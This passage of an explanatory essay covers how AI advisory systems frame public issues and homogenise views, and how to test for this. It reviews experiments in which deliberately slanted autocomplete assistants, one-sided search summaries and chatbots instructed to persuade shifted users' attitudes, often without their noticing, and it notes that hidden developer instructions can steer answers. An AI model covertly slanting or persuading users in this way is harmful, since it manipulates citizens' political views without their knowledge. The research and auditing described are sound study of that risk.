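# Framing bias and homogenisation in AI systems used for public deliberation: how to test for them and what the tests miss

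## What AI systems do in public deliberation, and what framing and homogenisation are

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons among members of a community about what the community should do. Some of it is formally organised. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen partly at random to resemble the wider population spends several weekends learning about an issue, discussing it and making recommendations. In a consultation, a public body publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. On online platforms such as Polis, people post short statements and vote anonymously on each other's. The rest is ordinary political talk. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, count even a pub conversation the night before an election as deliberation.

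Deliberation in formal settings is hard to scale. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). Open comment periods are open to everyone, but people mostly state their views without answering anyone else's, and officials struggle to learn much from large numbers of near-duplicate comments. Software that reads and writes text seems to offer a solution, since it can handle each extra participant with little extra computation. An advisory system is an AI system that informs, drafts, mediates or summarises in a public decision but does not take the decision.

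### Four jobs

Advisory systems do four jobs. The most familiar is answering citizens' questions about what a proposal would change, who supports it and what it would cost. They also help people write, for instance by turning a resident's rough notes into a letter to a councillor. They can draft a group's statement from what its members wrote, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does. Finally, they can sort thousands of consultation responses by theme and summarise them, a use that government ministers have promoted.

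Drafting and summarising leave more room for influence than they seem to. In Generative Social Choice, one of the projects that Lazar and Manuali review, researchers gave participants' statements and preferences to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and had it propose new statements that would attract more support than the existing ones. A sentence that no participant wrote can therefore end up as the group's position. In another project, Recursive Public, participants put statements about AI policy into Polis. A language model then summarised the main arguments and grouped similar ones, a second tool laid the arguments out on a map, and the exercise produced a list of priorities. Grouping two complaints together or separately affects how large each one looks on such a list. Lazar and Manuali remark that summarisation, taken to its limit, is a decision procedure, because it turns many inputs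 into one output.

They also describe a use beyond advice, in which a model stands in for a person in a vote by predicting how that person would judge options they have never seen. They think language models should be kept well away from formal decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

These jobs can also happen in sequence. A resident may read a chatbot's explanation of a proposal, write a response with the same chatbot's help and send it to an office that uses a similar model to summarise responses. If models of this family tend to leave out some consideration, it can be lost at any of the three steps.

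### How many people use AI for political information

Survey figures exist mainly for the first of these jobs, answering questions, and they depend heavily on what the pollster asked. US estimates of the share of adults who have used AI for election information run from 8% to 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University research group. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and the low one from the Pew Research Center, which asked 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026 whether they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

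Pew asked only about chatbots, one election and use at the time, and broader questions give larger numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% do at some point. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, a figure nearer the bottom of the range.

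The answer options in a survey also seem to affect its results. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots to get news, with only yes or no as answers, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). In August, it offered "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never" instead. This time, 15% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). Another 20% said "rarely", bringing the total to 35%. Growth between February and August cannot explain most of the gap between 13% and 35%, because the total was already 25% when Pew asked the four-option question in 2025. Many people who would answer "rarely" apparently say no when the choice is yes or no.

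Few U.S. adults ask chatbots about elections, but those who do ask about things that framing can affect. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that in the October survey 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These shares are based on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

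Far more people encounter AI text without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth are not sure whether they do. An audit that covers only chatbots therefore misses what is probably the more common way people encounter AI-written political information.

### How a model produces an answer, and where framing enters

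These systems are large language models. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They then train it further, using examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones, until it works as an assistant and follows certain norms of behaviour. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question asked twice seldom gets exactly the same answer. Newer models use the same process to generate intermediate reasoning before they answer.

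Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should bring in a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. The answer's framing can come from five places.

One source of framing is the training data. If most of what people have written about congestion charges concerns traffic flow, the model is likely to mention traffic flow first. Enríquez and colleagues note that minority viewpoints are often under-represented both in training text and in the summaries that models write. Another source is later tuning. If the people or rules that score a model's answers give higher scores to a tidy list of pros and cons, the model will tend to produce one whether or not the issue has two sides of equal weight.

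The developer's instructions come next. These are text that the company or a client places before the user's question. A council could instruct its chatbot to explain the benefits of the scheme, and residents would never see the instruction. Consumer products have instructions and tools that the bare model lacks, and the Algorithms+Elections Project criticises audits that query models through code and assume ordinary users get the same results.

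Many systems also retrieve documents and build their answers from them, so the documents' emphasis carries over into the answers. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that draws on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections, to avoid invented facts and partisan leanings. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings measure users' impressions of the guide, and readers can't easily notice that an answer omits a consideration they don't know about.

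Finally, the user's own wording can affect the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, who wanted to stop a Republican in the Los Angeles mayoral race. She reworded her request to Anthropic's chatbot Claude to ask for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic voting options, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. It would be odd to call that answer biased, since she had asked for partisan help. Bias is harder to judge when a user's phrasing leans one way unintentionally. Answers can also change depending on what the system has stored about a user, an effect called personalisation.

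An auditor who finds a lopsided answer does not yet know which of these caused it, and the remedies differ. A council can rewrite its instructions or change its document collection in an afternoon, but if the cause is the training data, its only option is to buy a different model.

### What a frame is

The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. To frame, for Entman, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and to do so in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four. The congestion charge looks like this under three frames:

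| Frame | Problem | Cause | Value at stake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Hours lost in queues | Drivers do not pay for the delay they cause others | Efficient use of the road | A charge high enough to clear the queues |
| Fairness | A new bill for people who have to drive | Jobs that buses do not reach | Fair treatment of rich and poor | Exemptions, or better buses first |
| Health | Dirty air beside main roads | Exhaust fumes | Protection of children and the sick | A charge that rises with emissions |

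An answer written within any one of these rows could be accurate in every sentence and pass a fact-check. But a resident who read only the traffic answer would have a different idea of what the argument is about from a neighbour who read only the fairness answer. People can also use the same frame to reach opposite conclusions. The fairness row as written suits opponents of the charge, but a supporter can also argue from fairness that the poorest households often have no car and would gain from buses that the charge pays for.

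Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. One is equivalence framing, which gives the same facts in different words. The classic example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C. A and C are the same programme, as are B and D, and all four have an expected 200 survivors. Describing the outcomes as deaths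 instead of lives saved reduced support for the certain option by 50 percentage points.

Emphasis frames make different considerations prominent, as the rows of the table do. For the congestion charge, opening with asthma rather than household bills is an emphasis frame, while "nine residents in ten would pay nothing" and "one resident in ten would have to pay" are equivalence frames.

The distinction matters for testing because an auditor can confirm that two equivalence frames have the same content, so any difference in how people respond must come from the wording. Emphasis frames differ in content, so some of the difference in response may be a reasonable reaction to different information. There is also no version without emphasis, because every answer has to put something first and leave something out. Most framing by advisory systems is emphasis framing. When the Algorithms+Elections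 Project compared the partisan slant of ChatGPT's answers with its memory of the user switched on and off, the differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the group found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

Framing bias is a systematic departure of a system's frames from a stated standard of fair presentation, not the mere presence of a frame. The departure must be systematic because answers vary by chance, so one lopsided reply proves little. The standard must be stated because a critic who says that an answer dwells too much on household bills must have some idea of how much would be right. A framing audit is a planned test of how a system presents issues, with chosen inputs, a scheme for coding the answers and a comparison.

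### What homogenisation is

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in the frames, arguments or wording found across answers, systems or people. It can occur at three levels.

Homogenisation can occur at three levels. The first is within a single model, which may give many people similar answers. For example, a hundred residents might ask about a congestion charge and nearly all get an answer that frames it as a traffic issue. This matters more when one product dominates. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, against 24% for Gemini, the next most popular chatbot. The second level is across models. If different models give similar answers, perhaps because their developers trained them on much the same text, a resident who consults a second chatbot may get much the same answer as from the first. The third level is among people, who may come to hold more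 similar views, or write more similar texts, than they would if they didn't use these systems.

Results at one level cannot be assumed to hold at the next. Each model could give nearly the same answer every time, while different models give widely different answers. People who read identical answers may continue to disagree, and people whose chatbots gave them quite different information may still accept the same polite rewrites of their letters. Wording can also vary while the arguments stay the same, so a count of distinct phrases can suggest variety even when every answer makes the same three points.

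Some similarity is harmless or even wanted. Every user should get the same polling date, and any competent answer about a congestion charge will mention traffic. Agreement that people reach after hearing each other out is one purpose of deliberation. To call similarity a loss, an auditor needs a comparison baseline, which is the result expected if the suspected fault were absent. For example, the baseline could be the spread of arguments in letters that residents wrote without AI.

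Framing bias and homogenisation are separate faults, and a system can have either without the other. For the congestion charge, taking a fair hearing for both sides as the standard, the four combinations come out as follows:

| | Varied answers | Uniform answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Each answer treats both sides fairly, and different answers raise different considerations | Every answer gives the same two arguments for and the same two against |
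| Slanted | Answers draw on health, traffic, business and climate, nearly always in favour of the charge | Every answer opens with the same argument in favour and plays down the costs |

The bottom right cell shows uniform bias, in which the same slant is equally strong in every answer. A test that only compares the answers with each other will not detect it, because the answers agree.

Fixing one of these problems can cause the other. A council that finds its chatbot is slanted might instruct it to give a fixed list of two points for the charge and two against. That would remove the slant, but every resident would hear the same four points. Those points might not cover the situation of a cleaner who drives to work at four in the morning because no buses run then.

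## Testing whether a system's framing changes what people think

An auditor can tell that an answer is lopsided by reading it, but finding out whether it changes anyone's mind takes an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to different systems.

A council might suspect that its chatbot is making residents more favourable to a congestion charge. To test for this kind of effect, researchers randomly assign participants to a slanted system, a balanced one or none, and ask for their views beforehand, straight afterwards and some weeks later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the system, so if their views end up further apart than chance would explain, the system caused the difference. Comparing residents who chose to use the chatbot with those who did not would be a poor test, because users probably differ from their neighbours in age, interest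 in the scheme and how much they drive.

Different comparisons isolate different things:

| Comparison | What a gap shows |
|---|---|
| Slanted system and no system | The whole effect of using that system, including new information and time spent thinking about the issue |
| Slanted system and balanced system | The effect of the slant |
| Balanced system and no system | The effect of consulting any system |
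| Systems slanted in opposite directions | How far apart two slants push people who all used a system |
| System and the same arguments as plain text | The effect of how the arguments arrive |
| Straight afterwards and weeks later | How much of the effect lasts |

In an invented example, average support for the charge starts at 50 out of 100 in every group and ends at 58 with the slanted chatbot, 53 with the balanced one and 51 with none. The slanted chatbot's effect is 7 points, of which 5 come from the slant and 2 from consulting a chatbot at all. The raw rise of 8 points overstates this effect, because support also rose by 1 point in the group without a chatbot. When people answer a question twice, their answers drift for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In particular, those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which statisticians call regression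 to the mean.

Asking for people's views beforehand makes the estimate more precise, but it can reveal the study's purpose or make people stick to the views they have just given. Asking some weeks earlier reduces both problems. The balanced group is harder to arrange, since somebody has to decide what counts as balance, and researchers often leave it out.

### Autocomplete with a slant

Some of the clearest evidence that a slanted system can change people's views without their noticing comes from studying autocomplete software, which suggests how to finish a sentence. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions steered the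 model towards praising social media for some writers and criticising it for others.

Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted answers in a survey after the task, where 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of unaided writers. Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Here d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, where 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

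Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had thought before it, and the assistant had shifted those recollections too. The comparison between groups is still valid because participants were randomly assigned, but it can't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of just reading its arguments.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received pro-testing autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words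 from GPT-3.5, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

People who wrote with the biased assistant held attitudes nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than unaided writers did, a little under an eighth of the scale's range. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. An earlier preprint of the same work, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded more cautiously that the added information did not fully explain the influence. That caution seems right. Participants saw the list before writing but the suggestions while writing, and they could skim the list, so the difference in effect does not show which feature of writing with the assistant mattered.

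About 30% of those offered suggestions accepted none, and their attitudes shifted as well. This comparison is weaker than the others because people chose whether to accept. But that choice probably makes the shift look smaller than it was, because people in the 2023 experiment who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted none should have started further from its position.

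The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose views the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes again moved in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's did not change. Many people already have firm opinions on these topics, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately picked one where entrenched views were less likely.

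Most participants noticed neither the slant nor its influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people who shared the assistant's opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it noticed an imbalance. An audit based on asking users whether a system seems fair would therefore have passed both assistants, even though researchers had built them to be one-sided.

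It is less clear why writing with a slanted assistant changes attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their views to fit what they have written, infer their views from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process itself. They interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had thought of what to say next. Writers then judged the suggested sentence instead of producing one, but felt in control because they could always delete it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

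That remark describes emphasis framing quite well. The writer checked whether each suggestion was true, but not whether it was one of the few points worth making. Bhat and colleagues also found that the more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it in their own words. Some of that correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the model continues whatever the writer has already begun.

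### Warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. They had expected a warning to help, but neither message detectably reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with chatbots instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short notice saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced attitude change by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot nearly always argued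 against the participant's starting position, so some of the change in the unwarned group was probably regression to the mean, which a warning could not prevent. The notice may therefore have reduced actual persuasion by more than 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a partisan warning. ChatGPT tried to talk each of 2,144 participants out of a view they held that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Telling participants that the model had learned from sources leaning towards the opposing party reduced the change in their beliefs by 23%. A stronger version, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside an opposing politician, reduced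 the change by 28%. Participants who saw the stronger version also wrote more and argued more.

The results may differ because someone in a conversation can answer back, while someone using autocomplete is trying to finish a sentence and has no one to argue with. But the experiments also differed in topic, model and wording, and nobody has yet tried the same warning in both settings. Sample size could matter too, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided 1,097 people among a control group and several versions of the treatment, and could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

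Even a warning that works can make people discount accurate answers as well as misleading ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made people less receptive to a chatbot that was correcting mistakes, and it lowered their trust in AI generally, though Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust. A council that relies on a notice above its chatbot should test the notice on that chatbot, and should check whether it also makes residents less receptive to accurate answers.

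### Summaries on search pages

Autocomplete affects people who are writing, but many more encounter AI text while looking something up. The most relevant experiment for them is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), in which Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results, with four on the topic's benefits, four on its harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The control group saw the results alone.

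The summaries contained only information already on the page, so the experiment comes unusually close to a pure test of emphasis. The selection and prominence of facts varied, while the available facts stayed the same.

Attitudes moved towards the summary in both directions, by 0.38 points on a six-point scale for benefits (d = 0.25) and 0.40 for harms (d = 0.27). The other outcomes moved less consistently:

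| Outcome | Benefit summary against none | Harm summary against none | Top of page against middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | Moved | Moved | Stronger at the top |
| Intention to use it | No significant change | Moved | No significant difference |
| Support for restricting or allowing it | No significant change | Moved | No significant difference |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the presence of a summary affected all three outcomes. Their joint tests for an effect of either kind of summary support this, but only the harm summaries had a significant effect on intentions and policy support when the two kinds were considered separately. This does not show that harm frames are stronger, because the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant. Placement had a modest effect on attitudes, which was clear only for the harm summaries.

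Support for a policy is probably the outcome that matters most for public deliberation, and here half of the manipulation had no detectable effect on it. An audit that measured only general attitudes would have missed this. Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic and among those who trusted AI. But participants reported their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary could have influenced those answers too.

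Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jakesch and colleagues included a balanced system. Both studies tested opposite slants, so the mere presence of an AI system does not explain the difference between the two groups. But neither study can show how far a slanted system moves people compared with a balanced one that might replace it, which a council choosing between two products would want to know.

### Moving earlier without moving further

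Measuring attitudes straight after people use a system can also mislead if they then talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, to one of three activities before a discussion. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and about how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone. The rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a policy by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

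The researchers recorded positions on a seven-point scale before the activity, after it and after the discussion.

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change over the whole study | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Over the whole study by Li and colleagues, people who used the chatbot changed their minds no more than people who watched the video, and the direction of change did not differ between the groups. The chatbot group had changed more before the discussion, but the video group caught up during it. If Li and colleagues had stopped before the discussion, they would have reported that the chatbot made people change their minds more. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some rethinking that the discussion would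 have prompted anyway.

Opinions also converged during the group discussions. The distance between the two most extreme members of a group fell by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Each fall is statistically significant, but that does not establish that they differ from one another. The discussions that followed the chatbot also scored higher for quality (d = 0.31 against the video). Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human readers.

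These results do not show that discussion corrects a slant, because the chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and avoid steering, so there was little slant to correct. Repeating the experiment with a slanted chatbot would be valuable, because citizens' assemblies are based partly on the hope that members will fill the gaps in each other's information. They are less likely to do so if they have all consulted the same chatbot.

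### Systems told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion concern models instructed to persuade. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the average condition, opinion ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's assigned position than in a control group. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from one of the studies a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

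Lin and colleagues, also in 2025, ran similar conversations about election candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a separate test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, although a point on a preference scale is not the same as a point of vote share.

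These figures, including the 9.4 points, measure the effect of particular models following particular instructions to persuade. They don't measure the effect of asking a chatbot what a congestion charge would do. A model told to persuade has an assigned side and chooses everything it says to serve that side. A model asked for information may lean one way, but it will usually mention the other side too, and nobody knows in advance which way it leans. The wording of the instruction also changes the size of the effect. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

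Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas someone asking for information expects help. In the autocomplete experiments, people's views shifted even though they suspected nothing. Ordinary use could therefore influence people more than the persuasion studies suggest, so the figures from those studies are not a safe upper limit.

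One of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings probably does carry over. Across their conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made strongly predicted how persuasive it was, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Ordinary informative answers also contain many checkable claims, so a system's choice of facts may matter more than the warmth of its writing. A proper test needs participants who merely ask about or discuss an issue, and a control group that does neither. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses this kind of design, where some participants discuss policy with a model and others chat with it about travel.

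### From the laboratory to public life

These experiments show that slanted systems can change attitudes. It is much less certain how much the systems people actually use change them. Some reasons for doubt suggest the effect is smaller than in the experiments, while others suggest it is larger.

The slants tested were deliberately strong. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. A commercial product might favour one side in only 55% of its sentences, and nobody has established whether the effect shrinks in proportion to the slant. Researchers could test this by using slants of several strengths and giving each a score on a scale from favouring one side to favouring the other. An auditor could then score a real system in the same way and use the results to estimate its likely effect.

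Most participants were also paid, and recruited through platforms that screen out people who fail attention checks. In Xu and colleagues' study, the median participant finished in under five minutes. Paid participants may read a summary more carefully than someone glancing at a phone, or they may care less about the issue and change their minds more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey, although their own participants stayed for seven turns on average and needed only two to be paid.

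All of these experiments also tested only a single session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not measure whether their effect lasted, so the month-long figures come only from systems told to persuade. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might absorb a little more of its slant each time, or might learn to discount it. Single-session experiments can't show which happens, and the two possibilities lead to very different conclusions about an office that gives all its staff the same writing tool.

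Outside the laboratory, a resident who reads a slanted summary may also hear from a neighbour, a newspaper and a campaign leaflet. These could cancel the summary's effect or, if they lean the same way, add to it. Tests should compare the system's output with what residents would otherwise have read, which is seldom nothing. If a moderately slanted chatbot replaces a more slanted leaflet, residents may end up better informed.

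Most of these experiments are also limited because they measure only whether people became more or less favourable to something. They would miss the change in a resident whose support for the charge stays at 50 but who comes to see it purely as a matter of traffic. To detect this, researchers should ask people to describe in their own words what is at stake, and count how often each group mentions each consideration.

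A council can avoid several of these limits by running a trial on its own system. It could randomly assign residents to two versions of the chatbot that it considers equally fair, such as one that opens with costs and one that opens with air quality, since it would be wrong to give them a deliberately slanted one. A separate survey some weeks later would show whether the order still affected residents' views.

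### Small effects and large audiences

Naaman responds to doubts about effect size by arguing that small effects matter when one system reaches very many people. He told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". This argument relies on homogenisation, because a weak bias that pushes everyone the same way can move average opinion more than a much stronger bias that varies at random. Suppose a system moves each of a million people by about three points, in directions unrelated to one another. The pushes nearly cancel, and the average moves by about three divided by the square root of a million, or 0.003 points. If the system instead pushes everyone half a point the same way, the average moves by half a point, however many people use it.

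But the argument assumes a lot. If 8% of voters in a state of seven million voters use chatbots for election information, the share Pew found among US adults in October 2026, that is 560,000 people. About one in 28 of them would have to switch their vote in the same direction to reach 20,000. We can't tell how many people would switch from a shift of two or three points on a preference scale, because most of those who move start far from the middle. If we instead count the six in ten who read AI summaries in search results, only one in 210 would have to switch, but most of those summaries have nothing to do with an election.

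To support the argument, researchers would need to show that a widely used system slants the same way for most of its users in ordinary use, and that a slant of that strength shifts people's opinions more than the sources the system replaces. They would also need to show that the shift lasts until people vote or respond to a consultation, and that it changes what they do. Experiments so far have shown parts of this, mostly with slants much stronger than anyone would expect in a normal product.

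Detecting small effects also takes many participants. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect a tenth as large, d = 0.02, needs about 40,000 per group. Few researchers can recruit that many people, though a company with a popular chatbot could do it easily. If a council tests its chatbot on 800 residents and finds no effect, it has reasonable evidence against an effect as large as the one in the search-page experiment, but almost none against an effect a tenth that size.

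## Choosing a standard of fair framing

Suppose an auditor reads 100 answers from a chatbot about a congestion charge and finds that 60% of the arguments in them favour it. The right figure might be 50% if each side should get equal space, 80% if most of the good evidence supports the charge, or 30% if the answers should summarise a consultation in which most people objected. An auditor who picks the figure after seeing the results can reach any verdict, so the auditor needs to write down the standard before reading the answers.

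Asking for a "neutral" chatbot doesn't settle which standard to use, because each of the three figures could arguably be called neutral. A system can only be neutral between particular things, such as two parties or all the people who answered a consultation.

### Six standards

| Standard | An answer is biased if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposing sides | One side gets more space, better arguments or warmer language | Someone has to choose the sides, and weak claims get as much room as strong ones |
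| Proportion to what participants said | A view's share of the summary differs from its share of the responses | People who respond may not resemble the public |
| Proportion to public opinion | A view gets more or less weight than its public support | Majorities can be mistaken, and small groups nearly vanish |
| Fit with expert evidence | It departs from the weight of the evidence | Evidence can't settle which values matter most |
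| Acceptance by users of all parties | Supporters of some party see a slant against them | Users miss omissions, and accurate answers can look slanted |
| Agreement with informed discussion | It moves opinion differently from a well-informed discussion | Few issues have a discussion on record to compare with |

Proportion can mean several things. Lazar and Manuali quote a criterion from the Generative Social Choice project: a summary must not ignore any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and whose members agree on one. If 1,000 people take part and the summary has five statements, a group of 200 who agree should have at least one statement that represents them. Listing the five most popular statements could give all five places to the same majority. An auditor can also compare the summary with a few responses picked at random.

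Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose a version of the public opinion standard in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*. A representative panel would study hypothetical cases, with a factual record and competing arguments, and give a decision and reasons. Models would get the same material, and those whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's would have an advantage in government purchasing. Frazier and Reddie admit that this would reward a model for sharing the public's mistakes. They also accept that on abortion or firearms there is no single public to match, since the average is a position that almost nobody holds. On such issues they would instead test whether a model represents the competing lines of reasoning fairly, which is close to equal treatment.

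### One answer, six verdicts

The standards often give different results for the same text. In an invented example, a council's system writes: "Supporters expect the charge to cut traffic and clean the air. Opponents doubt that traffic would fall, and say the charge would hurt people who have to drive. Both sides make reasonable points."

Nearly every evaluation of similar schemes found that traffic fell. In a poll, 52% of residents supported the charge. In the consultation, 800 of 1,000 responses opposed it, and 300 of those came from people who work at night, when no buses run. Support in a citizens' assembly rose from 52% to 65% after members questioned specialists. Residents who read the system's answer did not change their views on average.

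| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Pass | Each side gets two arguments at similar length |
| What participants said | Fail, if used as a summary | A fifth of the responses get half the space, and the night workers are missing |
| Public opinion | Pass | An even split is close to 52% and 48% |
| Expert evidence | Fail | It presents the fall in traffic as a matter of opinion |
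| Acceptance by users | Pass | In a survey, supporters and opponents both call it fair |
| Informed discussion | Fail | The assembly moved 13 points and readers did not move |

The council could add that nearly every evaluation found less traffic. The answer would then fit the evidence, but some opponents would probably start calling it slanted. No rewrite could pass all six tests, because a faithful summary of this consultation would show four-fifths of respondents opposed, while a faithful picture of public opinion would show about half of people opposed.

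The standard should depend on the system's job. Officials who read a summary want to know what people said, including what they got wrong, so the summary should give each view space in proportion to the number of responses that express it. An explanation for residents should follow the evidence on factual questions and treat the sides equally on questions of value. When a resident asks for help with a letter of objection, the auditor should check whether the letter states the resident's own objections.

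### False balance and the choice of sides

Equal treatment becomes false balance when the evidence strongly favours one side. For example, Xu and colleagues' mock search page on raw milk gave equal space to benefits and harms. That design was sensible for their experiment, but the page would mislead people looking for advice, since health agencies warn against drinking raw milk.

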